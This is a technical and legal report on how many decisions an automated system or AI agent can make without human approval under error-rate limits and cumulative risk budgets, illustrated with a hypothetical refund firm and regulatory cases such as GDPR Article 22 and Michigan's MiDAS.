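# Raising the share of autonomous decisions within limits on error and cumulative risk

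## The quantities being controlled and the problem they define

In selective automation, a computer system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to people. Online shops can handle refund requests this way, as can hospitals with scans and platforms with posts that may break their rules. It also suits robots and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or calling other software). The more cases the system decides alone, the more staff time the organisation saves. But every such system makes mistakes, and laws, regulators and contracts often limit how many it may make or how much harm they may do. The problem is to determine how much of the work the system can decide alone without exceeding those limits. Statisticians study this problem as selective prediction, known in older work as classification with a reject option.

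### A running example

A hypothetical firm decides 10,000 refund requests a day. For each request, a model proposes a refund or a refusal and gives a risk score, which is higher when an error is more likely or more harmful. The requests fall into four bands by score.

| Band | Share of requests | Requests a day | Errors if automated | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
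| B | 25% | 2,500 | 1% | 25 |
| C | 15% | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |
| D | 10% | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 2.45% | 245 |

A gate is the rule or model that determines for each request whether the proposed answer takes effect. The firm's gate is a single cut-off on the risk score, called the threshold. Requests that score above it are escalated, meaning they go to a member of staff. If the firm puts the threshold between bands B and C, the answers to 7,500 requests a day take effect without a person approving them first, so the autonomous share is 75%. Many papers call this share coverage or action rate. A refund issued without prior approval counts as autonomous even if a supervisor could still reverse it a week later.

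Bands A and B together produce 35 errors a day. The autonomous error rate, which the literature calls selective risk, is those 35 errors divided by the 7,500 autonomous decisions, or 0.47%. Dividing by all 10,000 requests instead gives the overall error rate, or marginal risk, of 0.35%. The overall rate equals the autonomous rate multiplied by the autonomous share, so it is lower whenever the firm escalates anything. The end-to-end error rate also counts staff mistakes. If staff got 2% of the 2,500 escalated requests wrong, that would add 50 errors and bring the end-to-end rate to 0.85%.

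| Bands automated | Autonomous share | Expected errors | Autonomous error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| A and B | 75% | 35 | 0.47% | 0.35% |
| A, B and C | 90% | 95 | 1.06% | 0.95% |
| All | 100% | 245 | 2.45% | 2.45% |

Suppose a contract allows "an error rate of at most 1%" without specifying which error rate the limit applies to. The firm may automate the 1,500 daily requests in band C if the limit applies to the overall rate, but not if it applies to the autonomous rate.

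A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate among the autonomous decisions. If the firm automated only 200 requests from band D, it would expect 30 errors, an overall rate of 0.30%. That is lower than the rate from automating A and B, yet 15% of the autonomous decisions would be wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, draw the same distinction for risks of any size, not only right-or-wrong errors. They point out that controlling the marginal quantity still allows a system to act on few but comparatively risky cases, whereas controlling the selective quantity suits users who want only low-risk cases automated. In one of their examples, drafting radiology reports, a clinician who receives a machine-written report cares how often such reports are wrong, regardless of how many other scans went to a human radiologist.

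All of these rates depend on being able to tell a wrong decision from a right one. The firm's policy mostly settles this for refunds, but it is less settled for AI agents. The reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) labelled 125 agent actions, a set weighted towards adversarial cases, and agreed only moderately on which were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is full agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level). An error limit on actions like these can be no more reliable than the rule used to label them.

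### Rates, totals and the optimisation problem

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, whereas cumulative risk is the total harm, expected or realised, from all autonomous decisions in a period or a task. If every error does the same harm, the firm can measure cumulative risk by counting errors, which come to 35 a day with bands A and B automated, or about 1,050 in a 30-day month. Usually the harm differs. In *CASEL*, a proposed control layer for AI agents, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong: a read-only search, which the agent can easily repeat, and an irreversible transfer. They therefore define the risk of an action as the probability of failure times the consequence of failure. A refund request with a 1% chance of error and $2,000 at stake has an expected loss of $20, ten times that of a request with a 4% chance and $50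 at stake.

Expected losses add up to the expected total even when the errors are dependent, as Zhang and colleagues note, but dependence can move the realised total in a given period far from that expectation. If one fraud ring learns to imitate band A customers, the firm may see hardly any errors for weeks and then several hundred in a day, even if the long-run average is unchanged.

The problem can now be put in words. The firm wants the largest autonomous share for which the autonomous error rate stays at or below an error limit α and the cumulative risk stays within a risk budget B. In symbols, for N requests:

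maximise (1/N) Σ aᵢ  subject to  Σ aᵢpᵢ ≤ α Σ aᵢ  and  Σ aᵢpᵢcᵢ ≤ B

Here aᵢ is 1 if the system decides request i alone and 0 if it escalates, pᵢ is the probability that the autonomous decision would be wrong, and cᵢ is the harm a wrong decision would cause. Replacing α Σ aᵢ with αN turns the first condition into a limit on the overall error rate. Each limit has a shadow price, which is how much the firm's autonomous share would rise if the limit were one unit looser.

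The share of autonomous decisions is the quantity to maximise because a gate can meet both limits by escalating every request, an outcome that *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes as "trivially safe". According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv formulated the aim statistically in 2017 as choosing the threshold that makes coverage as large as possible while keeping selective risk under a target with high probability. The usual methods do not guarantee a minimum coverage. A buyer who needs at least 60% of requests automated therefore needs a separate guarantee, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* presents the joint guarantee on risk and coverage as its own addition to the earlier work.

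A rate limit and a budget are both useful because they respond differently to growth. Say the firm has an error limit of 0.5% and a budget of 40 errors a day, with every error counting the same. Automating bands A and B satisfies both. Then a holiday sale doubles the volume to 20,000 requests, in the same mix. The autonomous error rate is still 0.47%, within the limit, but the expected errors rise from 35 to 70, which exceeds the budget. Band A now uses 20 of the 40 errors, and the remaining 20 cover only 2,000 of the 5,000 requests in band B, so staying within the budget reduces the autonomous share from 75% to 60%.

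Bai and Jin show that holding the marginal risk at α over m cases caps the total expected risk at αm. For a batch of known size, this cap is a fixed budget, and they recommend the marginal measure for that purpose. But the cap rises with m, so an organisation that can tolerate only a fixed total expected risk B has to lower α to B/m as m grows.

### Calibration and ranking

The formula uses probabilities, but the gate has only scores. A score is calibrated when its values match observed frequencies, so that 4% of the requests scored at 4% turn out wrong. In band C, that means 60 errors in 1,500 requests. If the true number were 120, a firm that automated bands A to C would get 155 errors a day instead of the expected 95, and an autonomous error rate of 1.72% instead of 1.06%. The firm can check calibration only on a finite sample of past cases, so any guarantee based on that sample has a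 failure probability δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong.

To be useful, a risk score must rank requests well as well as be calibrated, giving the highest scores to the requests the model gets wrong. A model that scored every request at 2.45% would be perfectly calibrated, because 245 of the 10,000 are wrong, but its gate would have no way to separate requests and could automate none of them under a 1% limit on the autonomous error rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. For the refund firm, such a ranking would allow 9,755 autonomous decisions a day with no errors, compared with 7,500 decisions with 35 errors. No real firm would reach that figure, because the ideal assumes that no request is inherently unpredictable.

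Poor calibration and poor ranking also need different fixes. The common ways of recalibrating a model stretch or compress its scores but barely change their order. Rabanser and Papernot found that they therefore do little to close the gap to the perfect ranking. Scoring methods helped when they could reorder cases, for instance by using richer features or combining several models. Earlier studies disagreed on whether calibration helps a system to abstain, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that it depends on whether the method changes the ranking. They also separate ranking error from other causes of the gap, such as noisy labels and a model too weak for the task, which adjusting the score cannot fix.

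Stretching the scores does change the order in one common case, when the gate ranks requests by probability times harm. A request with a 1% chance of error and $1,000 at stake (expected loss $10) should rank above one with a 4% chance and $200 at stake ($8). If the score wrongly doubles the 4% to 8%, the second request's expected loss rises to $16 and the order reverses. Calibration therefore matters more to a firm with a risk budget than to one with only an error limit.

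Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of ranking in a simulation of agents that carry out tasks of 20 actions each. A gate that ranked actions by failure probability alone let a seriously harmful failure through in 14.75% of tasks. Ranking by probability times consequence cut that to 5.82% with the same amount of computation, though the share of actions needing human approval rose from 6.9% to 12.6%. In their own controller, which also considers the resources each kind of check requires, uncalibrated probabilities raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful failure by 1.2 percentage points, from 7.02%. These results suggest that including the consequence reduces serious failures much more than calibrating the probabilities does. The simulator assumes how well checks and approvals work, so the results are useful for comparing rules but not for estimating how much harm a real agent would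 do.

### History of the problem

The reject option began with machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how to recognise numerals in magnetic ink when printing faults blur them. In his paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), the machine may identify a character or "reject if the data are ambiguous". Chow gave each outcome a penalty, which was higher for a misreading than for a rejection and higher for a rejection than for a correct reading. The penalty could also differ between misreadings, because, as Chow observed, taking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than taking it for a nine.

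A second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Rejected patterns were rescanned or inspected manually, and Chow called a rule optimal if it rejected as few patterns as possible at a given error rate. This is the refund firm's problem without the risk budget, and with errors counted over all patterns. The optimal rule rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − t, for a chosen t between 0 and 1. Each accepted pattern then has a probability of at most t of being wrong, so the autonomous error rate cannot exceed t either.

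Chow also stressed that rejections usually outnumber the errors they avoid, because some rejected patterns would have been read correctly by the machine. The refund firm escalates 2,500 requests in bands C and D to avoid 210 errors, and the model had the right answer to the other 2,290. The first rejections avoid the most errors per request. Escalating band D avoids 150 errors per 1,000 requests, compared with 40 for band C and 10 for band B.

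Chow's optimality proof assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, but in practice they are estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites a finding by Fumera and colleagues that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, which is especially likely in unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, separates two reasons to reject a case. It may be ambiguous, because the available facts do not determine the answer or the model is too simple to capture it, or it may be novel, because it is too unlike anything in the training data. A customer's report of a missing parcel with no tracking record is ambiguous, and more training data will not help. The first request about a product the firm launched yesterday is novel, and a model may answer it wrongly with high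 confidence, so a risk score based only on the model's confidence can miss it.

Robotics research addresses a similar problem through adjustable autonomy, a system's ability to change its own level of autonomy while it carries out a plan. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses four levels. With no autonomy, a person performs the action. Under verified autonomy, the robot must get approval before each action. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while a person stands ready to override it, and under unsupervised autonomy, it acts with nobody watching. By the definition used for the refund firm, only the last two levels count towards the autonomous share. Escalation raises a difficulty for robots that it doesn't for refund requests, because a moving car must hand control to a driver safely, which is as much a human-factors problem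 as an engineering one. The paper sets that handover aside and has the robot choose among the levels that law, ethics or technical limits permit in each situation, picking the one that minimises the total cost of the task, including human effort.

With AI agents, the question has become whether a single action can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 calls that agents made to outside tools through the company's public interface, and used the company's model, Claude, to classify them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted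 the agent more often, so many of them had moved from verified to supervised autonomy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple gate for such agents. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. Each test protects against something the other two miss. But if the spending limit applies to each purchase separately, an agent can make a hundred purchases under the limit, and only a budget for total spending would stop it.

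### The control loop

A working system repeats five steps. First, the model scores the case. Second, the gate compares the score with the threshold, and either the answer takes effect or the case goes to a person. Third, staff review and decide the escalated cases, with limited time and errors of their own.

The fourth step is feedback. The firm learns the right answer for the requests its staff examined, but not for the autonomous decisions, whose error rate is the one being limited. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory on this condition, in which the system sees the true answer only when it abstains. Complaints reveal some mistakes in the autonomous decisions, but a customer who received a refund by mistake has no reason to complain. The firm therefore needs audits, in which a person checks randomly chosen autonomous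 decisions. Auditing 150 of the 7,500 autonomous decisions made each day would find, on average, fewer than one error a day.

In the last step, the firm adjusts the threshold, the score or the model. It may have to do so even if its own software has not changed, because of drift, a change in the cases or the model that makes old error estimates wrong. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Assured Autonomy* that before a system gains autonomy, each safety property it depends on should have a measurable signal, a response agreed in advance and a named owner for escalations. Before band C goes live, the refund firm would therefore decide which audit result would send those cases back to staff and who has the authority to order the return.

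## Where the limits come from in law, regulation and contracts

The optimisation problem takes the error limit α and the risk budget B as given, but few laws supply either number. Some rules forbid a system to decide certain cases alone, however accurate it is. Others require that a person be able to supervise the system, or that its operator publish an error rate, but do not cap that rate. Numerical caps are more common in contracts, such as a hospital contract with a 5% limit on errors. An organisation has to work out for itself what these rules mean for its gate.

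### Bans on deciding alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) counts cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as legal effects. The regulation's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

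If the ban covers a case, aᵢ must be 0 whatever the value of pᵢ, so a more accurate model does not loosen the limit. Refusing a $20 refund may be too minor for the ban to cover. But if the refund firm closed a customer's account on suspicion of fraud, it would be ending a contract, and Article 22 would probably apply.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017, human involvement takes a decision outside the ban only if it is meaningful, "not a token review". Otherwise, a firm could avoid the ban by having someone click to approve each decision. Suppose the refund firm's staff accepted the model's answer to all 2,500 escalated requests without looking at the requests. The firm would report an autonomous share of 75%, but a regulator could reasonably put it at 100%.

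The EU's Court of Justice extended the ban further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only supplied scores, and banks decided on the loans. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, but gave no percentage for "strongly". A supplier of risk scores can therefore fall under Article 22 even if another company's employee signs every decision.

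In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as Article 22 and Article 13, which covers the information people must receive. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could end in permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The breach was the lack of human review and information, so it did not depend on how many deactivations were mistaken. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

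Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that a European Commission proposal would loosen what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and a day later White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council was heading into talks with the other EU institutions. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026.

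Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A firm may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A tighter restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For the refund firm, the change moves the required human work from before the decision to after it. Review on request takes staff time but does not reduce the autonomous share, because the decision has already taken effect.

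The British Act also contains two tests of human involvement. For most organisations, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For the intelligence services, a person counts as involved if they had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An analyst who could have intervened but never did would satisfy the second test but probably not the first. Ministers can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. The share of a firm's decisions that legally count as autonomous could therefore change without any change in its staff or software. The UK data protection regulator consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

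California's rules on automated decision-making technology will bind businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo's explainer. They cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care, so they would not cover ordinary refunds. Their test of human involvement is more practical than the one in the European texts. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Consumers can opt out of automated decisions in many cases, although a business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Opt-outs limit the autonomous share, so if 10% of applicants opt out, it cannot exceed 90% even with a perfect model.

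### Duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

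Article 14 sets no general minimum for the share of decisions that people take, and no maximum for errors. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where in most uses two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, and Article 15 requires them to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The provider therefore has to choose an error limit like α and test against it, but the Act does not set the value.

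These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. For those products, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where the other law protects people equally well.

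The Act will apply to a high-risk system deployed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that deploys a system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

### Error rates that platforms must publish

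The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on the accuracy and use of automated moderation, but it sets no error limit. Under Article 15, a platform's transparency reports must describe its automated moderation and include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language. Platforms also file a statement of reasons in a public database for each removal or restriction, and mark whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

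The share of restrictions marked as fully automated covers only decisions that went against a user. When a classifier scans a post and leaves it up, that is also a decision without human approval, but it generates no statement of reasons and so does not appear in the database. Two platforms that automate every removal would therefore have the same published share, even if one sent no other posts to a person and the other had staff examine millions of borderline posts and leave them all up.

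The Act does not define the error rate, and the choice of definition can change it by an order of magnitude. Suppose a hypothetical platform automatically removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal against 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 10,000 posts. It could report an error rate of 1% (restored posts divided by removals) or 20% (restored posts divided by appeals). Because many users never appeal, a random audit of all the removals might find that 4% were wrong. All three figures omit harmful posts that the software missed. The audit figure is the most useful for a regulator worried about censorship, but a regulator worried about illegal content would need a separate sample of the posts left up.

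The share itself may be unreliable too. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. The Commission has since prescribed common reporting templates, with data collection from July 2025. These make the reports easier to compare, but a restored post still shows an error only if somebody reviewed it.

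### Michigan's fraud determinations

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could issue a finding of fraud if they did not answer in time. The state could then impose a penalty of four times the disputed benefit and collect it from wages and tax refunds.

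The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. An early review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93% were wrong, the figure most accounts repeat. The agency's fuller results, released in 2017, separated the findings that MiDAS made alone from those that involved staff.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
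|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the gap of 41 percentage points does not measure how much the staff helped. The staff may have received easier cases, or cases with better evidence. The 44% is more informative on its own, because it is a higher error rate than anyone would have agreed to in a contract, and it occurred even with the kind of human involvement Michigan provided.

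The denominator matters here too, because these are errors per finding of fraud. Suppose the software had also cleared a million claims correctly in the same period. Its error rate over all decisions would then have been about 3.3%, and a 5% limit on that rate would have permitted all 34,200 false accusations. A limit meant to protect the accused has to apply to the share of accusations that are false. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

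### Whether oversight duties make systems safer

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. The 41 policies Green examined rely on a person to notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes, but research on how people work with algorithms gives little reason to expect this. A government can then adopt a faulty system and point to the overseer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line employee rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

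Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the duties serve accountability as well as accuracy. According to Rijo, Article 22 exists to keep a human answerable for outcomes that change lives. People affected by a decision can then complain to a named person who has the power to reverse it. Oversight duties are also easier to enforce than error limits. The Dutch authority could establish that Uber had no adequate review without checking which of thousands of deactivations were justified.

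The reply is convincing about responsibility but doesn't answer Green's point about safety. It is also strongest when the law places the duty on the organisation, as in the Uber case, and weakest when a clerk with a few seconds per case carries the responsibility alone. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for British public bodies from LOTI and Shoosmiths, already calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent, not just for a person to be present. Those criteria don't set an error rate, so an organisation that wants both accountability and accuracy needs an error limit as well as the oversight duty.

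### Turning a clause into numbers

Each kind of rule enters the optimisation problem at a different place, and each leaves something for the organisation or its regulator to settle.

| Typical requirement | Effect on the gate | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No solely automated decisions of a given kind | aᵢ = 0 for every such case | Which effects are significant, and how much review is enough |
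| A right to opt out | aᵢ = 0 for people who opt out | How easily people can find and use the option |
| Effective human oversight | Escalations must fit the reviewers' time | What makes oversight effective |
| A duty to report the error rate | No cap, but enough audits to estimate the rate | Which errors count, and the denominator |
| Errors of at most 1% | α = 0.01 | The denominator, time window and δ |
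| Losses of at most $50,000 a month | B = $50,000 per month | Whose losses count, and whether they are expected or realised |

The time window over which errors are measured can matter as much as α. Suppose the refund firm automates bands A and B under a contract that caps the autonomous error rate at 0.5%. It makes 7,500 autonomous decisions a day, so the cap allows 37 errors, and the firm expects 35. If errors occur independently, the count will exceed 37 by chance on about one day in three. Over a 30-day month, the cap allows 1,125 errors and the firm expects 1,050, so it will exceed the cap in only about one month in a hundred. A daily window would therefore force the firm to escalate many more requests to leave a margin, while a monthly window would let it have a disastrous day and still meet the cap.

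The failure probability δ depends on whether the firm must prove compliance or its customer must prove a breach. Suppose the limit is 1% and an audit of 3,000 autonomous decisions finds 27 errors, a rate of 0.9%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%, which includes the limit, so neither side can prove its case with that confidence. If the contract requires proof of compliance, the firm must automate less or audit more, but if it requires proof of a breach, the firm can continue as before.

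US food assistance law is unusual in specifying nearly all of this in its text. A state can owe the federal government money if, for the second year running, there is a 95% statistical probability that its payment error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. The national rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024, so the limit was about 11.5%. The error rate is end-to-end, covering mistakes by both staff and software, and is measured in money over a fiscal year. The 95% requirement protects states, because the federal government must be nearly sure of a breach before it can charge for one. A state slightly above the limit will often pay nothing. A patient would want the opposite rule for a system that reads scans, requiring the hospital to be nearly sure that the error rate is low enough.

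A risk budget needs similar care, because contracts cap liability more often than harm. If each of the firm's 1,050 monthly errors costs a customer $60, the total harm is $63,000 a month. If the contract limits the software supplier's liability to $50,000 a month, the firm or its customers still bear the other $13,000. To set B, the parties have to agree on how much harm they will tolerate, including harm to people who never signed the contract.

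Statisticians can calculate how each choice affects the autonomous share, but they cannot decide how many wrongly refused refunds are worth one fraudulent payout, or whether a high error rate for speakers of one language is acceptable when the average is low. These choices are political when a public authority makes them, and a company that makes them is still deciding about other people's losses. A usable clause for the refund firm would state them openly. It might say that in each calendar month at most 0.5% of autonomous refusals may be wrong, that the firm must show this with 95% confidence from randomly chosen audits, and that expected losses to customers may not exceed $40,000.

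## Choosing which decisions to automate under an error limit

Once a contract sets the error limit α and its denominator, the firm must choose which requests to automate. The best rule is to automate requests whose probability of error is below a threshold, which is usually well above α. For example, under a 1% limit on the autonomous error rate, the refund firm should automate most requests that have a 4% chance of a wrong answer.

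### Deriving the threshold

Leave the risk budget aside for now, and let x stand for what the system knows about a request. The earlier aᵢ and pᵢ then become a(x), which is 1 if the gate acts and 0 if it escalates, and p(x), the probability of a wrong answer. With E for the average over all requests, and the terms of the error limit gathered on one side, the problem becomes:

maximise E[a(x)]  subject to  E[a(x)(p(x) − α)] ≤ 0

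This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. Every request has the same value because each adds one autonomous decision, so the firm should automate the safest requests first. At a limit of 1%, the 5,000 requests in band A may contain 50 errors but are expected to produce only 10, which leaves 40 to spare. Band B has an error rate of exactly 1%, so it uses all of its own allowance. Each request in band C exceeds its allowance by 0.03 of an error, so the 40 spare errors cover 1,333 of the band's 1,500 requests. The firm therefore automates bands A and B and 1,333 requests from band C, for an autonomous share of 88.3%. It expects 88.3 errors in 8,833 autonomous decisions, or 1%.

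The general solution uses a Lagrangian, a formula that charges a price λ for using up the constraint instead of enforcing it outright. The gate then maximises

E[a(x)] − λE[a(x)(p(x) − α)] = E[a(x)(1 − λ(p(x) − α))]

Because the gate can choose a(x) separately for each request, it should act whenever 1 − λ(p(x) − α) is at least zero. Rearranged, the rule is:

act when p(x) ≤ α + 1/λ

The penalty λ must be just high enough to meet the error limit. The firm's threshold falls in band C, where p(x) is 4%, so 1/λ is 3% and λ is about 33.

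No gate that meets the limit can automate a larger share of decisions than the threshold rule. Such a gate has a constraint term of zero or less, so its share is at most its value under the penalized formula. The threshold rule has the highest possible value under that formula, and its value equals its share because it uses up the limit exactly.

At exactly 4%, acting and escalating have the same value, so the formula does not determine which 1,333 of the band C requests to automate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that an optimal gate can accept such boundary cases at random with a fixed probability, which for the refund firm is 40/45, or 89%. Two customers with identical requests might then get different treatment by chance. A finer score avoids most of this, because few requests tie at the threshold. The score need not equal p(x),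 as long as it ranks requests in the same order and the firm finds the right cut-off.

A firm that refused to automate any request with more than a 1% chance of error would stop after band B, with 75% of requests automated. The other 13.3 points can be automated only because band A is safer than the contract requires. A customer in band C faces a 4% chance of a wrong answer under a contract that limits errors to 1%. If the contract is meant to protect each customer, it has to cap p(x) for each request.

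### What a looser limit buys

The multiplier λ is the shadow price of one error. If the contract permitted one more error a day, the firm could automate about 33 more requests from band C. Raising α increases the error allowance for every autonomous decision, so the shadow price of α is λ times the autonomous share, or about 29. Raising α by 0.01 percentage points therefore adds about 0.29 percentage points to the autonomous share.

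| Limit on the autonomous error rate | Largest autonomous share | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 88.3% | 88 |
| 1.05% | 89.8% | 94 |
| 1.10% | 90.3% | 99 |
| 1.15% | 90.6% | 104 |
| 2.45% | 100% | 245 |

Raising the error limit from 1.00% to 1.05% adds about 1.5 percentage points to the share of requests automated. At 1.06%, all of band C is automated, and every further request comes from band D, where the model errs 15% of the time. Each additional permitted error then lets the firm automate only about seven more requests, and raising the limit from 1.10% to 1.15% adds a third of a percentage point. At this stage, improving the model may help more than loosening the contract's error limit. If the firm halved the error rate in band C to 2%, it could automate 91.8% of requests under the original 1% limit.

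A 1% limit on the overall error rate instead allows 100 errors a day, however many requests the firm automates. Bands A to C use 95 of these, and the remaining five allow the firm to automate 33 requests from band D, so the automated share is 90.3%.

### A limit compared with a price on escalation

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a form of Chow's rule that sets a fixed cost for each escalation. If c is the cost of an escalation divided by the cost of an error, the system should act when the probability of error, p(x), is at most c. For example, if an error costs the firm $50 and a staff review costs $2, c is 4%, the same threshold that the 1% limit produced. In general, an error limit of α gives the same threshold as setting c = α + 1/λ.

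Franc and colleagues showed that the best gate has the same form in three problems: applying a penalty to each escalation, maximising the share of automated decisions under an error limit, and minimising errors at a required share. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) found the same correspondence between a fixed penalty and a cap on the share of cases a system may escalate. A limit is useful because nobody has to convert errors and staff time into a common unit. That conversion is fairly easy for refunds, but few hospitals would want to state how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal one missed cancer.

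Chow's rule with a fixed c and a limit on the average error rate can automate the same requests under one mix of cases but different requests under another. The rule keeps treating each request the same way when the mix changes, while the limit changes which requests are automated to control the average. Suppose a product recall moves 2,000 requests a day from band A to band C. With c still at 4%, Chow's rule accepts bands A to C as before. The autonomous share stays at 90%, but the firm expects 171 errors and an autonomous error rate of 1.9%. Under the 1% limit, band A leaves room for only 24 extra errors, enough to automate 800 requests in band C, so the autonomous share falls to 63%.

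The limit can also let a firm automate riskier requests merely because it has more low-risk ones. If the firm gained 10,000 more band A requests a day, perhaps by counting automatic confirmations as decisions, it would have 120 spare errors. It could then automate all of band C and 536 band D requests, each with a 15% chance of error, even though those requests had not changed. This could not happen with a price on errors, and a firm with a rate limit can prevent it by adding a fixed ceiling on p(x).

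A price and a limit also lead to different decisions when the trade-off between errors and share is not convex, meaning that a riskier group of cases comes before a safer one as the threshold rises. Suppose a poor score places band C ahead of band B. Under a 1% limit, the firm would accept band A and 1,333 requests from band C, then stop at a share of 63.3%. No price would lead it to stop there. If escalation were cheap, the firm would automate only band A. If escalation were expensive enough to justify accepting band C first, it would be worth continuing through band B to 90%. With this ranking, small changes in the limit can also have large effects. Raising α from 1.05% to 1.06%, for example, would lift the share from 64% to 90%. The remedy is to correct the ranking so that band B comes before band C.

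### The risk–coverage curve

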